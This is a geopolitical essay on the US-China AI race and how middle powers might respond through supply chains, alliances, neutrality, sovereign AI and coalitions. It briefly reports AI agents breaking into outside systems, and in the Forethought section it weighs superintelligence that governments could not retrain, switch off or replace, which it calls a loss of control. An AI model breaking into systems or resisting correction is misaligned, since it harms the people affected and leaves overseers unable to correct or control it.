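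Experts expect little from talks between the United States and China on AI safety. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

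### What this conduct reveals about leaders' beliefs

One way to judge what leaders believe is to compare their actions with what they would probably do under different beliefs.

| Conduct | If leaders expected decisive superintelligence soon | If they saw AI as a very valuable technology | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip sales | Stop selling China any useful AI chip | Sell older chips and restrict the best ones | Licensed the H200 and tightened other controls |
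| Chinese chip purchases | Buy as many as possible | Favour domestic suppliers | Ordered few H200s, according to Bessent |
| Control of projects | Put the leading projects under close state control | Leave development mostly to companies | Left it to companies, with more direction in China |
| Talks | Seek binding limits, or refuse talks that might slow them down | Discuss AI alongside trade and safety | Held the first dialogue during trade talks |

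Most of the last column fits the belief that AI is very valuable, but neither government seems to be acting as if superintelligence will soon decide which of them survives. Trade remains important enough to moderate their behaviour. For instance, China threatened countermeasures after the November chip rules, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of restrictions on mineral exports to the United States.

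This inference is about governments as a whole, but officials within them disagree. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that he began a planning exercise for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room to work out how the United States and China might behave in a race. Sullivan considered catastrophic AI a real possibility, while his successors have been more sceptical. A new president could therefore change American policy even if the technology stayed the same.

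Sullivan's exercise also shows how much can stay hidden, because its details are still classified. Either country could have a secret programme, perhaps inside a data centre that a company runs for ordinary customers.

Calm public behaviour offers limited reassurance but can't rule out a secret race, because a government sprinting for superintelligence in secret would try to look normal. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that a government is secretly sprinting. Public behaviour like today's would be 60 per cent likely if it were, and 90 per cent likely if it were not. After seeing that behaviour, the analyst should lower the suspicion only to about 22 per cent.

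The United States and China are bargaining over chips and minerals and setting up a way to explain accidents to each other, so a deliberate attack by either on the other's AI programme looks unlikely for now. Their conduct is much weaker evidence that they will negotiate a halt, since neither has offered to limit its most advanced AI if the other does the same.

If AI progress slows, the same mixture of competition and talks could lead to a lasting balance, or continue through a plateau. If AI soon automates its own research, the two countries could end up in the uncoordinated race that Amadori and colleagues describe without either government deciding to start one. Their companies would already be competing to build more powerful systems, and the governments would have a hotline but no agreement on when to stop.

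## How middle powers could position themselves

Other countries have to plan around a race that they can neither win nor stop. In June 2026, American allies saw how exposed this leaves them. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the affected models for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Washington later lifted the restrictions.

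### What middle powers hold

Middle powers do have some means of influencing the superpowers, though most of them work only against certain targets or for a limited time.

| Asset | Main holders | Against whom it works | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines, materials, memory chips and factories | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | The United States; less so China, which already cannot buy the best products | Until the superpowers have their own supply chains |
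| Nuclear weapons | France, United Kingdom, India | A state that threatens the owner's survival | While enough weapons would survive a first strike |
| Large markets | European Union, India, Japan | AI companies more than governments | While those companies need foreign customers |
| Energy, minerals and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Norway, Kazakhstan, Indonesia | Whichever superpower runs short | Until it builds or finds enough elsewhere |
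| Diplomatic weight | Most middle powers, especially in groups | A superpower that wants an agreement or international support | Until it needs neither |

Nuclear weapons are a poor tool for stopping another country's AI research, even though they look like a middle power's strongest asset. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes any nuclear red line on AI as "hazy and terminal". Nobody can say exactly which training run would cross it, and the threat has no milder version, so France could not carry it out against a superpower without expecting its own destruction. India's land-based missiles also cannot reach the United States, though they can hit China, and Britain relies on American-made missiles. Nuclear weapons are much better at protecting their owner from conquest, at least if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence.

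Governments can influence companies through public purchasing and access to their markets. Public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. But a superpower that expected to win the race within months would care much less about lost sales.

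Countries with cheap electricity or spare land may gain less than they expect from hosting data centres. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income states could end up hosting them without gaining any say over AI. Diplomatic roles cost less. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, suggests that middle powers could act as independent evaluators of AI systems and as neutral parties in verifying agreements. Middle powers can take on either role only if the superpowers invite them.

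### Dutch machines as a test case

Amadori and his co-authors argue that no middle power can reliably deter a superpower from racing. They accept that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but they expect the superpowers to develop domestic supply chains within "a handful of years".

The best case for testing this is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Suppose the Dutch government tried to stop the race by banning all exports of these machines.

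Withholding EUV machines would hardly affect China, because ASML is already barred from selling them there. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align with American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy* (Quah, 2026). ASML still sells China an older type of machine, but a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would end those sales too, according to Henry Farrell's essay *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. The Netherlands has therefore used up most of its leverage over China at Washington's request.

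The ban would hurt the United States more, but slowly. Machines already installed in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere would keep making chips. Even if the supply of new chips stopped, American companies would still have their existing chips and could keep improving their algorithms, as they could during a blockade of Taiwan.

Washington could also retaliate. Its export rules already cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology, and it could restrict the sale of AI chips to Europe. Farrell mentions a thought experiment by European researchers in which the Pentagon decides that losing control of ASML's machines would be as dangerous as nuclear proliferation. Washington might then try to impose joint governance on the company, which would amount to nationalising it. If the Dutch sided with Washington instead, China might withhold rare-earth metals.

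Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to find a way round it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge. EUV machines took decades to develop and would be much harder to replace, though a superpower with very capable AI might develop its own faster than past experience suggests.

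The test supports Amadori and his co-authors on the main point, since the Netherlands could slow the race but not stop it. A delay of a year or two could still help if the superpowers used it to prepare for verification. The ban would have to begin early, because a leader that already had enough chips to finish the race would lose little.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that cannot stop the race can ally with the superpower it thinks will win. In this strategy, called the Vassal's Wager, it hopes that its patron will build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a great war and then respect its ally's independence. The last of these is the hardest to secure, because the ally would have no recourse if the winner broke its word.

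Allies can bargain today because their patrons need them. When the United States passed subsidies in 2022 that discriminated against foreign electric cars, South Korea objected through its parliament and president, lobbied to use a loophole, and sought joint action with Japan and the EU. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less reason to listen to such objections. Rendall and colleagues write that such an advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no government stands above the others, into hierarchy.

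Allying with a superpower makes sense only if it leaves a middle power better off than staying neutral. War between the superpowers or loss of control over AI would harm allies and neutrals alike, so the comparison depends on what happens if one superpower wins. Suppose the winner would have a 70 per cent chance of respecting a loyal ally's independence, a 50 per cent chance of respecting a neutral country's and a 20 per cent chance of respecting that of its rival's ally. A neutral country then has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its independence, whoever wins. An ally has a better chance only if its patron is more than 60 per cent likely to win. If the two superpowers are equally likely to win, the ally's chance is 45 per cent.

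These numbers are invented, but they show why the wager appeals more to the leader's allies than to the laggard's. They also leave out the effect of the ally's help. If Japanese and Dutch equipment helped the United States win, it might also speed up the race and leave less time for safety work.

### Neutrality while the superpowers' aims are unclear

A middle power cannot easily choose a side when the superpowers have not decided what they are competing for. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, finds three views of victory within the American and Chinese governments. A superpower seeking military superiority would keep its best AI away from other countries, one seeking economic supremacy would sell AI as widely as possible, and one seeking a larger sphere of influence would offer AI in exchange for loyalty.

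The best aim also depends on what nobody yet knows, such as how useful AI will be to armed forces, how far the best models will stay ahead of freely available ones, and whether chips will remain scarce. Middle powers therefore have to guess what the technology will do and what the superpowers will want from it. Leicht describes three worlds they might face.

- In a **securitised world**, both superpowers lock up their best systems, and a middle power needs a patron. To get access it must be too useful to cut off and secure enough to trust with secrets.
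- In a **mercantilist world**, AI is for sale in the way that oil is. A middle power needs a reliable source of income, and can buy from both sides. Neutrality works best here.
- In a **world of clashing doctrines**, the United States restricts its AI while China spreads cheaper models. A middle power must choose between an expensive place near the frontier and a cheap one some way behind it.

Events since Leicht wrote fit the last of these fairly well. The June cut-off showed that Washington is willing to restrict access even for allies, while Chinese companies keep releasing open models close to the frontier. A country that settled for the Chinese models would save money, but it might regret that if a restricted American system suddenly became essential to its defence.

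Neutrality can be an active policy. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India and finds that they delay and hedge, align with others on selected issues, and mediate between competing sets of rules. These strategies all depend on both superpowers wanting the neutral country's cooperation. Neutrality would offer little protection once one superpower could dictate terms to everyone.

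### Sovereign AI

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines a sovereign AI strategy as one that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. This is a much more modest goal than self-sufficiency. The paper gives middle powers four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining systems from several suppliers.

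To specialise as the Netherlands and Taiwan have, a country has to make a good guess about what AI will need in the 2030s and keep hold of what it builds. Chatham House regards Britain's failure to stop Google buying the AI company DeepMind in 2014, for just over $500 million, as a major strategic loss.

Japan, for example, hedges by using American chips and cloud services while also working with domestic companies such as SoftBank and paying for Japanese-language models for government use. This mix takes skill to manage, and suppliers in each bloc may come to distrust a customer that also buys from other blocs.

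Sovereign AI is most useful as insurance. A country with its own computing and an adequate open model could keep its hospitals and ministries running if Washington cut off access again. It would not have a system that could compete with superintelligence, and it would often still depend on foreign hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

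### A shared frontier project

A more ambitious plan is for middle powers to build frontier AI together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a country without its own frontier models must either rely on foreign systems, whose owners can restrict service or withhold the best versions, or refuse them and fall behind economically and militarily. They think a group of countries could escape this choice by pooling computing power, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, although some of the 87 now work in those two.

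Leicht has also come to favour a joint project. In an interview that Tom Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leicht put the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. If computing power were proportional to spending, the allies would have a little under a fifth as much as those companies, which would put them about eight months behind with equally good algorithms. They might do better by concentrating on research while the American companies served customers, but they would do worse if American spending kept growing and theirs did not.

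Organising a joint effort may be as hard as funding it. Brookings contrasts Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering a product, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had little capital and no single party responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Brookings therefore wants governments to commit in advance to buying part of what they need from a joint effort. It also warns that Washington might respond by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to apply pressure.

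A shared project that came close to the frontier would add a third competitor to the race. Its members would gain more influence in any negotiation, but the project could also lose control of its AI, and a frightened superpower might want to sabotage it.

### Guaranteed access and complementary industry

Forethought, a research organisation, published a plan in 2026 for middle powers to leave frontier AI development to the superpowers. The plan assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that the United States needs its allies' chips, equipment and support to beat China. Forethought argues that middle powers should help the United States on condition that their companies get AI on the same terms as American ones and their armed forces get comparable access.

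Middle powers could give a great power more to lose from cutting them off by hosting secure data centres, using frontier AI throughout their economies and buying large stakes in the companies that make it. They could also build what AI needs to produce goods, such as factories, robots, batteries and solar panels.

The plan also needs a threat. Forethought sees only one credible alternative to begging Washington for access, which is to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, and admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. Later, allies might demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. These would resemble the sabotage threats of MAIM, but would be harder to arrange because the United States would have to install them voluntarily.

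**Who would receive the gains.** The plan could keep middle powers prosperous if most of the benefits of AI go to the people who use it. Forethought gives two reasons to expect this. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value, especially when they compete on price. And most of the factories, skilled workers, brands and business relationships that AI would work with are outside the United States.

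Suppose AI adds 100 to the world's annual output and American AI companies keep 20. If the other 80 goes to the owners of everything else used in production, in proportion to the size of today's economies, other countries receive about three-quarters of it, or 60. If the AI companies could keep 80, other countries would receive only 15. They would also lose out if American robots and factories replaced theirs. If their share of the other inputs fell from three-quarters to a quarter, they would receive 20 even if the AI companies still kept only 20.

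Forethought fears that the United States could by default produce 99 per cent of world output. Segal writes that if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs huge amounts of power, chips and capital, middle powers "will never be able to catch up". In *Plausible Tomorrow 3*, a Dutch scenario from Clingendael, EU countries are digital colonies that have traded sovereignty for access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues, more hopefully, that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

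Much of this disagreement is about how completely AI will replace human skill and existing industry. The hopeful view is more convincing for AI that still needs people and foreign factories, and the pessimistic view for superintelligence that can design and run its own factories. Even if a country grew rich on American AI, it could depend on it too heavily to defy Washington, as Amadori and his co-authors warn.

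**Building restraint into superintelligence.** Forethought suggests a second stage if middle powers cannot keep up economically. They would first ask for a pause, and would also demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. The winner of the race could grow as rich as it liked, while citizens of weaker countries could be wealthy by today's standards and live without interference.

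This demand resembles Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantee, but Forethought identifies a deeper problem than making the AI's refusals reliable. The promise binds the United States only if no future government can retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with an obedient system or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. The AI would therefore need more power than the government. Outsiders checking the promise would have to judge who would win a conflict between the AI and the people trying to overrule it, which they could not do by inspecting a training run alone.

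That would be a loss of control, even if humans chose it and the AI treated them well. Nobody could correct a mistake in the AI's values, so a middle power would be accepting the risk of an AI with flawed values in order to avoid the risk of a hostile superpower.

Forethought expects power to pass gradually to AI systems that respect other countries, with no clear moment when the handover becomes irreversible. Middle powers lose influence as the leader pulls ahead, so Forethought urges them to start with smaller requests now. They could ask to see the documents that set out how AI in the US government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

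### A coalition pressing for a halt

All of these strategies accept that someone will probably build superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes using the same economic assets to prevent this. Coalition members would accept inspections, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and limit imports of AI services from them.

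The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's output and its population. The EU has only about a quarter of the required population, but the EU and India together would roughly meet both requirements. Waiting for this threshold would protect the first countries to sign from American or Chinese retaliation while the group was still weak.

Penalties would rise as an outsider moved closer to superintelligence, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would act together, so a superpower could not single out one of them for punishment. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

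The coalition might eventually give the superpowers a reason to join. If China joined, for example, the United States would face isolation from China as well as from the middle powers, and might prefer to join too. But this works only while trade matters to the superpowers. According to the proposal, a state that expects total victory might accept enormous temporary costs, so even complete isolation might fail.

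Agreement among the members would also be hard to keep. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) points out that middle powers differ in their interests and values, and that either superpower may try to thwart them. A country that exports chips would lose much more from an embargo than one that exports food.

### Where each strategy pays

The table sets the strategies against the six endpoints. The entries are judgements that follow from the arguments above.

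| Strategy | One state's dominance | Loss of control | Great-power war | Lasting balance | Halt or joint project | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassal's Wager | Pays if the patron wins and keeps its word | Fails | Fails; allies may be targets | Pays: protection, at the cost of freedom | Pays a little, through the patron's influence | Pays a little |
| Neutrality | Fails; the winner needs no broker | Fails | Pays if the fighting stays away | Pays: both sides compete for support | Pays: a role in verification | Pays: a free choice of suppliers |
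| Sovereign AI | Fails unless the winner allows it | Fails | Helps keep basic services running | Pays | Pays below any agreed ceiling | Pays well |
| Shared frontier project | Fails unless it stays close to the leader | Fails, and may add to the risk | May become a target | Pays: a third centre of AI | Gives members a seat, but may have to close | Pays as members catch up |
| Access and complementary industry | Pays only if the guarantee binds the winner | Fails | Fails if supplies stop | Pays well | Industry keeps its value | Pays well |
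| Coalition for a halt | Fails if it acts too late | Pays only by preventing it | May prevent war, or provoke a clash | Gives up trade for some safety | Pays: this is its aim | Costs trade for no benefit |

Most strategies benefit a middle power under a lasting balance or a plateau, when the superpowers still need customers and allies. No strategy protects a country after humans have lost control. The coalition is the only strategy whose main aim is to make that loss of control less likely, but it would also waste the most if superintelligence proved impossible.

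### A Gulf host of American data centres

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows how a country's position depends on how the race ends. It was the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme to build huge AI data centres. According to Chatham House, it used its money, energy and location to gain access to advanced models and American infrastructure. In return, it accepted dependence on American technology.

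If the superpowers settle into a lasting balance, this is a good deal for the UAE. American companies have a reason to protect a site they have paid for, and the UAE can earn money from it for decades. A plateau in AI progress would also suit the UAE, as long as demand for computing holds up. If progress stopped because the methods had failed, customers might want fewer data centres, leaving the UAE with expensive buildings it couldn't fill.

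The bargain is much weaker if the United States gains a decisive advantage. The UAE could threaten to seize the chips or cut the power, but it would control only a small part of the leader's computing power. If its share were 5 per cent, switching it off would set the leader back by about a week at the recent pace of progress. A superintelligent economy could also produce energy elsewhere. If China won, a country hosting American data centres would start out aligned with China's rival.

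In a war, the data centres would be targets. They could be attacked even if the superpowers were not fighting each other, as Iran's reported attacks on Gulf sites in March 2026 show. War can also easily interrupt the region's trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (2026) describes one such case, Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz. If humans lost control of AI, the UAE could disconnect the machines on its territory but not copies of the AI elsewhere.

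An agreement to halt would bring inspectors to the site and might rule out training new models there, which is the site's most profitable use. The UAE could still serve customers from there, and it might offer to host a monitored centre if both superpowers trusted it.

The UAE can improve its position without leaving the alliance. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", which includes written guarantees of access, staff who can test and run foreign systems, and a way out if the terms get worse. Keeping an open model ready for use would make that exit easier. Supporting international oversight would address some of the dangers that no contract with Washington can remove.

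### What middle powers have done

Two blocs now compete for members. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the EU followed in late June 2026 despite earlier opposition from France. In July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members.

Many governments want the benefits of both the US and Chinese AI blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of the Chinese organisation three weeks later, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Indonesia joined the Chinese group, and its officials say it should be able to belong to both. The Saudi company Humain has a deal for Nvidia chips but launched a platform in September that runs on a Chinese open model.

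Washington is trying to narrow this choice. The State Department said in October that trusted partners in Pax Silica cannot also take a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision. A draft letter that Reuters reported in August went further by objecting to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China. Brookings points out that such wording could also cover a joint project among America's own allies. Neither Reuters nor the State Department has said whether the letter was sent.

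Governments have also spent money on sovereign computing, though much less than American companies. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. The first will probably not operate until mid-2028. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra. According to South Korea's science ministry, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

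The broadest joint action so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September. By then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into outside systems. Twenty-two leaders support the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, the UAE and Kazakhstan, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They want mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain capability levels. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international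 body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The call is not binding and sets no limits. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the call does not explicitly ask for a slowdown. It also imposes no penalties on the superpowers, so it falls far short of the coalition that Amadori and his co-authors propose. But it shows that a varied group of countries can agree on a text within weeks when an incident frightens them.

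Britain did not join at first, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the UN that it would lead on a global agreement (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026). On 12 November Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office). They agreed to explore shared hosting of computing power, joint work on military AI, and closer cooperation in testing advanced systems. The statement does not commit either government to spending money.

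These choices fit hedging best. Kazakhstan has joined both blocs and signed the call for oversight, and the UAE has signed the same call while pursuing alignment. Europe, Japan and South Korea are developing sovereign AI as a partial safeguard while staying in the American camp. Their alliances resemble the Vassal's Wager, but the governments mostly describe them as ways to get chips, investment and secure supplies, rather than as bets on who will build superintelligence. No middle power has publicly threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States to stop the race or keep access to AI, and none has declared the race a nuclear red line.

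Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that other advanced economies are this cautious because they underestimate how fast AI is improving, and that they damage their own position as a result. At least some officials have heard the warning: Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, which urges preparation for superintelligence. A government could understand the warning and still hedge, because hedging works well in the futures it considers likely and the bolder strategies would immediately anger a superpower. Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend steps that make sense either way, above all a secure place in the supply chain. They expect that leverage to be useful in almost every future, and most useful if progress is fast and the best AI is hard to copy.
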